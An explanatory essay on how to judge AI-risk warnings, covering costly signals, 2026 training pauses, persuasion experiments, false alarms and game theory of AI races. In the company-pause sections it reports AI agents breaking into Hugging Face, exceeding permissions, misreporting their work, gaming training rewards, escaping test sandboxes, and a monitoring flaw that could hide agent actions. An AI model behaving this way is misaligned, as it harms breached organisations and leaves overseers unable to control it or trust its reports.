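An act can be more informative than words if it requires a sacrifice. A costly signal is a sacrifice that a sincere speaker would find worth making and an insincere one would usually avoid. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in the 1970s with the example of education. Employers can learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to complete. A large sacrifice is not enough by itself, because if sincere and insincere companies would both spend a billion dollars on security, the spending doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

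CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that includes promises where the speaker loses something only if he breaks them. It also distinguishes upfront costs from continuing ones, such as ongoing verification. A company can regret an upfront cost and carry on, but a continuing cost repeatedly tests its commitment.

Suppose an executive would cancel a profitable model with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. If the starting estimate is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, then it would be real in 100 of 1,000 such situations. The executive would cancel in 50 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. A cancellation would therefore raise the estimate from 10 to about 53 percent.

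Few acts deserve that much weight, because giving up money is better evidence that a person believes something than that it is true. Suppose a researcher has a 90 percent chance of coming to fear AI if the danger is real and a 30 percent chance if it is not, perhaps because his colleagues are frightened. He then gives up a fortune to warn the public, proving he is sincere. A listener who had put the danger at 10 percent should still raise that estimate only to 25 percent, because the researcher was three times as likely to form this belief if the danger is real as if it is not. Giving up a second fortune would not raise the estimate further; that would take better evidence about AI.

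### The pauses and the shelved model

In 2026 the companies could cite actions as well as statements. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.) OpenAI did not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

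OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. It estimated that its new monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, a continuing expense. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of both the pause and the costs.

OpenAI also had an obvious motive for its August pause besides fear of catastrophe. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and any company in that position would want to repair its security before it lost customers or faced lawsuits. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own rules also required it to slow work on GPT-6 Astra until the model, which it would release in early September, had the right safeguards. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the break-in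 seriously, but weak evidence that it feared anything worse.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI again had an embarrassing failure to correct, but this time the public could check part of the story. During the pause, OpenAI had its agents try to escape from their restricted environments, which exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the Brotli project has since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. Anyone with the expertise can therefore confirm that the flaw was real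 without trusting OpenAI.

OpenAI gave up something more visible on 28 September, when it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, says the model was due in October and that OpenAI expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. However, the company lost only an improvement, because it still had the earlier Astra.

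Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that The Wall Street Journal didn't name the evaluations. Readers therefore could not check the comparison.

The reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would also have worried a company that cared only about sales. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and did things it had no permission to do, and few customers would want to leave such an agent unsupervised with their files. Still, technology companies often release products with known faults, so shelving the model is some evidence of sincerity. Suppose a listener thought there was a 50 percent chance that OpenAI meant its warnings, and judged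 that a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to shelve this model. The listener should then raise the chance that OpenAI is sincere to 67 percent, but this change does not concern the risk of extinction itself.

Anthropic took similar steps after its models entered real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It had also paused, for several weeks, higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by then. Anthropic did not say how much the delay cost, and it had the same practical reason as OpenAI to fix its security. Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal such a pause, so it may also have wanted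 to match OpenAI's reputation for caution.

Anthropic's actions in the spring are more telling. In February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after seeing signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Around the same time it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the engineers alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic's account places most of that work earlier. The company had no public scandal to answer in April, so public relations explains these actions less well than it explains the August pause. But they also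 served its commercial interests, since a model that cheats in training is a worse product and a good model is worth protecting from theft. Outsiders again depended on Anthropic for the details, though it said it was planning an independent review of the incidents with METR.

Coxon's resignation was a clearer signal than any of the pauses. He left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Someone who wanted both money and attention could have waited and then published the same post, so greed doesn't easily explain why he left early, though Mills gives no value for the shares. Anthropic knew the terms of his contract and could have contradicted him if he had misstated them.

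Coxon did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning was unlikely to raise their price because he had accused that company too. He may still have wanted fame or a future job in AI safety. Mills adds that researchers who had earlier left over safety, particularly from Google, "presumably" did so after their shares had vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* repeats this as fact for most of them. Even if it is true, those researchers may have been just as sincere as Coxon but had less to lose by the time they spoke. His sacrifice also can't show that he understood the danger better than they did.

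### Checks that make motives matter less

Listeners who can check what a speaker says don't have to rely on guessing at motives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold information but cannot lie about it. The listener then only needs to notice what is missing. For example, if a company lets inspectors watch nine safety tests but not the tenth, the inspectors can reasonably guess that the tenth went badly.

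AI companies' own test results don't yet work this way. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed some of Astra's scores between the first and final versions of its launch announcement. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that the revised scores were the company's best estimate of the model's performance. That may be true, but an outsider with only the two announcements could not tell whether the changes were corrections or embellishments.

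Outside evaluators with access to an AI company's systems can check them for weaknesses. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review they had carried out at OpenAI earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. So a listener who distrusts OpenAI can trust METR and Redwood about the weaknesses, but has only OpenAI's word for the repairs. Evaluators with the permanent access that Amodei proposed could check the repairs too.

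Evaluators may have interests of their own, especially if the company chooses them and can replace a harsh one with a friendlier one. Other industries have faced this problem. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, argues that the United States built "trust infrastructure" for aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals and could do the same for AI. Passengers board a plane without deciding whether the airline's chief executive sincerely cares about safety, because they expect inspectors to have examined the plane.

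Published incident reports let outsiders learn from failures, including those that embarrass the company. In its assessment of the summer's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A company that sells reliable models has little commercial reason to invent such a failure, though Anthropic also cited the difficulty as a reason for the coordinated slowdown it wanted. A report is most convincing when somebody else holds part of the evidence. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them can object if OpenAI's public account doesn't match their records. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic missed one break-in for seven months.

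A company can also commit in advance to how it will respond to a particular event. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity by, for example, finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploiting them without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and restricted work on the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Comparing OpenAI's actions with a rule it had already written is easier than judging whether Altman was frightened.

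Such a commitment still leaves the company a lot of freedom. OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards are sufficient, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of their own safety advisory group. A company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its promise to pause. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that statements of commitment cannot signal ethical intent by themselves, because they have to match what the company does. A stated trigger is much more useful if someone outside the company checks whether the model has reached it.

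### When is it fair to judge a claim by its source?

Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The mistake is easiest to see when a speaker offers an argument that the listener can examine. For example, Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because a single company that refuses to take part could endanger everyone. That argument is equally good or bad whether or not he owns shares in Anthropic.

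Amodei's interests become relevant when he asks people to take his word for something, just as a court wants to know whether a witness has been paid. If he says that recursive self-improvement has sped up work inside Anthropic, nearly everyone who hears him has to rely on his honesty and judgement. Many warnings combine argument and testimony. His forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet rests partly on the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders have investigated, and partly on his own sense of where the technology is heading. A listener can accept the investigators' findings and discount the forecast.

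Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, shows how to use suspicion well. He recommends "healthy skepticism" towards Amodei's essay of January 2026 because Anthropic's soaring value might affect Amodei's analysis. He then examines the essay's principles one by one and agrees with many of them. Amodei claims that laws can spare small companies by exempting those below a certain revenue, but Frazier points out that start-ups dispute this. Amodei's stake gave Frazier a reason to seek a second opinion, though the start-ups also have an interest in the matter.

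It is reasonable for people who can't assess the technical evidence to rely more on judging the source. They can ask who has no stake in the answer, who has spoken against their own interest, and who has been right before. But distrusting a source only justifies setting its testimony aside, not believing the opposite or dismissing other people who make the same claim for independent reasons.

According to the record on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that talk of extinction is not a corporate publicity stunt, though he granted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. A listener who accepts both points should discount the exaggeration and judge the underlying argument separately.

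## Do catastrophe warnings persuade people or wear them out?

Warnings of an AI catastrophe persuade some people, especially those who have not heard the arguments before. But the effects in the largest experiments are small, and there is little evidence that fear of extinction moves people to act. Nobody has shown that repeated warnings about AI have worn the public out. Research on tornado warnings suggests this could happen, though researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter.

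### What people believe after reading a warning

In the largest test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

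One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

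The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31* |
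| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential harm only slightly more seriously. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest answers.

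Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If it did, headlines about existential risk should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. Only one estimate in the table is negative, a fall of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Even people who had just read about extinction considered immediate harms more likely.

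This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about politics, because participants can rate both dangers highly while a senator with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

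Longer and more frightening material may have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, the 97 who passed a reading test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI. The researchers compared answers before and after the reading, without a control group for this part of their study. They also asked different questions about testing the second time, which may account for some of the change. If the loss of confidence is real, a frightening enough warning could make the companies' proposals less believable, because those proposals depend on safety tests.

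Studies with weaker methods report more dramatic results. In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent supported federal regulation more strongly. These figures may overstate the change, because people who have just read something meant to alarm them can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

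Most of these readers also heard only one side. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" informal poll in which the organization tried out arguments for AI risk on the American public in 2024. A reader commenting on the results at AI Impacts noted that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the effect. The poll is weak evidence, but it is a reminder that warnings outside an experiment usually draw counterarguments.

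### Who changes their mind in a discussion

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a discussion at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched before-and-after surveys from 89 of them.

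Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer.

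Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which is a little worrying because they had spent only an hour listening to one speaker.

This audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the results are weak evidence of how a doubter would have reacted. Some may also have felt pressure to give higher answers after listening to him, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares also helped write the study.

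*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of whom had excellent records as forecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material and argued with one another. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

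After eight weeks of argument, the two groups' estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart. Their disagreement was partly about speed, since the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at about 30 percent, not far below the worried group's 40. The participants also identified evidence that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator finding, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. People who can name such evidence in advance are skeptics in the strict sense, even if discussion barely changes their views.

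The two studies are compatible. Arguments can change the minds of people who are new to them, but people who already know the arguments seem to need new facts.

### From fear to action

People can believe a warning and still not act on it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

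The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message three or four times. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may rate everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

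Because the scores are relative, last place doesn't show that the extinction messages had no effect or put people off. A respondent who found all 18 messages moving would still have had to reject some. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the average for its theme. A single clumsy message about extinction could have had a similar effect. Respondents also only predicted what would make them act, and their predictions may not match what they would do.

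The authors want the public to help reduce the risk of extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act too. They plan to win support by talking about jobs and children, then use that support to get safety tests and independent audits that would also guard against catastrophe. They had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But the Seismic Foundation had already done research that pointed towards talking about jobs and children instead, so they were not neutral about which strategy was better.

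They acknowledge that their plan might produce only superficial rules, such as age limits for chatbots. It could also backfire with a distrustful public. Parents who join a campaign to protect children may feel used if they later learn that its organisers were mainly worried about superintelligence. That would give cynics a good example of people in AI safety hiding their real aims.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages partly to people avoiding thoughts of death, though they admit they have not tested this for AI. A simpler explanation is that people have more pressing worries. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Many of those who rejected it argued that other threats were more imminent, and about 23 percent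 denied that AI would cause extinction.

A real event may do more than either strategy. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned dials to show their reactions to a script about AI. The July script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced these warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about, and found that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect".

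But the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The firm's summary gives no sample sizes, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A more useful finding may be that participants in July supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People who want such rules may not need to convince everyone that AI could cause extinction.

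### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The conservatives in July might have been reacting to the speakers or to the claim. An experiment could separate the two by giving people the same warning of AI catastrophe and changing only the name attached to it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

In the nearest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave groups of Americans either good or bad news about AI's environmental effects, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. The 2,142 participants, including a control group that read nothing, then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Bad news lowered the rating by about 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. Good news raised it by about 20 points in both cases. Whether the news came from a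 scientist or a journalist made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, the appeal of AI-enabled fridges.

But neither messenger was selling AI, so the experiment did not test the suspicion that surrounds Altman and Amodei. Older research suggests that suspicion of a source can make a message much less persuasive, at least at first. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about atomic submarines, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the articles persuaded a net 23 percent of readers when the source was trustworthy and about 7 percent when it was not. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because readers remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

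Speakers can also overcome distrust by arguing against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

Coxon fits this pattern fairly well, since he gave up shares to criticise his employer. Whether executives fit it depends on what the listener thinks regulation would do. To someone who expects strict rules to cost Anthropic money, Amodei is like the criminal asking for stronger courts. Many Americans suspect that the companies' proposals serve the companies themselves, and to them he would sound like the criminal asking for weaker courts.

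### When the warned-of disaster does not come

The false-alarm effect, also called the cry-wolf effect, is a weaker response to a warning because earlier ones did not come true. Some of the best data on it comes from tornado warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. If people had stopped taking shelter, that would explain the pattern, but casualty records don't show who took shelter.

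Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone regions. Those who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Respondents' impressions of accuracy partly reflected the actual record of local warnings.

Other researchers found no such effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents believed tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. If people don't notice false alarms, they have no reason to become complacent.

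Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Participants decided repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was wrong more often for some groups than for others. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions.

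These studies suggest that false alarms can weaken the response to later warnings, but that a few more or fewer may not matter much. This lesson from tornado warnings is harder to apply to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, but Musk's 2014 warning had no date, so nobody can say it has failed. Coxon's colleagues did give a date, the end of the decade, and many people will remember it in 2030.

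People also can't build a good track record by warning of extinction. If such a warning came true, nobody would be left to credit the speaker, so every one that people can look back on appears wrong, whether the danger was imaginary or humanity was lucky. Smaller predictions, such as a forecast that AI agents will soon break into real companies, are therefore a better test of a speaker's judgement.

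LeClerc and Joslyn's results support giving a probability, as Hinton did when he called a 10 percent chance within a decade reasonable. Listeners who remember the 10 percent have little reason to feel deceived if the decade passes safely. The disadvantage is that almost no outcome could show that he was wrong.

So far there is no clear sign of fatigue. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls up to 2025, the share of people worried about losing control of AI held steady at about 60 percent. A strong false-alarm effect should have lowered that share, unless new incidents offset it. Coxon also reached his enormous audience nearly 12 years after Musk's warning.

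### When the warning prevents the disaster

An alarm can also look false because people heeded it. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that computer systems in banks, power stations and hospitals might fail. One widely quoted estimate put the worldwide cost of checking and repairing systems at $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated the danger or invented it to make money.

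The quiet new year could not justify that conclusion. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that the danger was real, and a 95 percent chance that repairs would prevent serious failures if it was. A quiet day would then be 95 percent likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not. Seeing one should lower their estimate that the danger was real only from 50 to about 49 percent.

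The skeptics' best argument is that Italy and South Korea started their Y2K repairs late, spent much less than the United States or Britain, and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old, custom-written software and benefited from corrected products that suppliers sold worldwide. Systems that nobody had repaired properly did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The danger was real, but some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

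A successful slowdown in AI would cause the same confusion. If companies paused, fixed a serious fault and then carried on safely, the public would see only a delay and no disaster, and people who had called the warning a hoax would feel vindicated.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

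The warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge than the one about the Year 2000 problem because two graduate students ignored the precaution and published their own replica of the full model in August 2019. OpenAI's delay could not have prevented much misuse after that, and still no wave of it appeared. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, but the alarm about that particular model looks mostly false. However, OpenAI had been more tentative than the headlines and described its decision as an experiment in responsible release. Its broader worry has also held up better than its worry about GPT-2. Even Karl Bode complains of a flood of worthless online content.

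In April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei and Clark had since co-founded, made a similar announcement. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations first, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had reason to wonder whether this was another false alarm or another advertisement.

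This time they did not have to rely on the company, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares in Anthropic, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could have broken into a well-protected company. But it does show that Anthropic had not made up the model's abilities.

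Even a well-founded alarm of this kind could later look false. If the selected organisations repair the flaws in time, the attacks that would have exploited them won't happen, and people may remember Mythos Preview as a false alarm, as they do GPT-2. Publishing each flaw once it is safe would help prevent that, because independent experts could then judge how much damage an attacker might have done.

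## How can distrust block an agreement that most parties want?

Distrust can block an agreement even if all AI developers would rather slow down together than race. Each will keep racing unless it thinks the others are likely enough to slow down too, so two developers that would both have kept an agreement can fail to make one.

### How much trust a slowdown needs

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one of them. The other's scores follow the same pattern.

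| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint scores highest because it is safest and neither developer falls behind. Racing against a restrained rival wins customers but also creates danger, so it scores 3. If both race, the danger grows and neither gets ahead. A developer that holds back while its rival races scores 0, because it loses its customers and still faces the danger.

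This is an assurance game, in which neither developer gains by racing if the other holds back, or by holding back if the other races. If *p* is the probability that its rival will hold back, a developer scores 4*p* on average by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by racing. Holding back is therefore better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A developer that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that both held back. If the rival is equally unsure, both race and each scores 2 instead of 4, although neither is greedy or wrong about the danger.

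Monitoring can help even if it makes no one more honest. Suppose inspectors would notice within weeks that a rival had started racing, early enough for the restrained developer to catch up before it lost everything. Restraining alone might then score 1 instead of 0. Restraint would score 1 + 3*p* on average, which beats racing when *p* exceeds one-half, so the developer that was 60 percent sure would now choose restraint.

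The stakes also affect how much trust is necessary. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) analysed a race between states to build superintelligence. In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With those scores, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. They conclude that inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

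But fear of the rival can raise the threshold. If restraining alone scored −8 in the first table, because the rival would then dominate the world, a developer would need to be about 91 percent sure that the other would also restrain itself. Treasury Secretary Bessent's view of a Chinese victory is close to this. Someone who holds that view can want a common slowdown and still refuse any that depends on ordinary trust.

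### When trust is not enough

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival scores 5 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that is certain its rival will hold back should race, because 5 is more than 4. It should also race if it is certain its rival will race, because 2 is more than 0. Trust cannot solve the problem, because a developer that is sure its rival will keep the agreement still scores more by breaking it.

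Enforcement can change developers' incentives. If a regulator imposed a penalty worth 1.5 points on any developer that raced, racing would score 3.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one. The developers would again be in an assurance game, where restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. With a penalty above 2 points, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

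The threat of retaliation can sometimes prevent cheating without a regulator. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a prisoner's dilemma played repeatedly may come to resemble a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. With the scores above, a developer that cheats gains 1 point once and then loses 2 points in every later round, because its rival races too. It comes out ahead by cheating only if it cares less than a third as much about each round as about the one before. But the threat depends on there being later rounds, so it would not deter cheating if recursive self-improvement gave the first cheater a lead that nobody could ever close.

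### Which picture fits AI?

People who dismiss the danger don't see either kind of dilemma. If AI is safe, a mutual race is better than a mutual slowdown, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which two players who are always safe can expect to earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Trust in other developers won't matter to someone who puts the risk at 1 percent until evidence about AI raises that estimate.

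People who accept the danger but call restraint hopeless usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep racing even if its rivals stopped. Their best evidence is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and Google released four frontier models within weeks of signing the White House accord. But a company that would rather stop, and expects its rivals to continue, behaves the same way as one that would rather race. We could tell them apart only by seeing what a company did when it was confident that its rivals had stopped, and no frontier company has been in that position.

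Supporters of an international agreement usually assume an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same order of preferences as the first table, with 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. Its evidence, like Katzke and Futerman's, is mainly an argument that the winner of a race would suffer too. Katzke and Futerman start from racing advocates' belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, the builders might lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government.

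This is a good reply to someone who wants to race for military dominance, because it starts from their own premise. It applies less well to the commercial models that Amodei wants to slow down, because the companies that make them can profit for years without dominating anyone. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

Two economists have tried to work out which picture applies to companies that care only about profit. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms' behaviour depends on how high that risk is:

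- At low risk, both race. Neither can be relied on to keep pace with safety research, because racing pays more whatever the other does.
- At intermediate risk, either a lasting race or a lasting slowdown can result, depending on what each firm expects.
- At high risk, a slowdown can last, but an unconditional race can't, because the leader would gain by easing off even against a rival that never did.

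The model also gives the range of risk levels in which distrust can do harm. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The intermediate range runs from a risk of (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, so its width is (1 − *g*)β. Expectations therefore matter over a wider range when a rival's progress hurts more and a narrower range when safety research is faster. In one example from the intermediate range, a leader whose rival keeps racing would earn only about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing, but that loss is enough to make it race.

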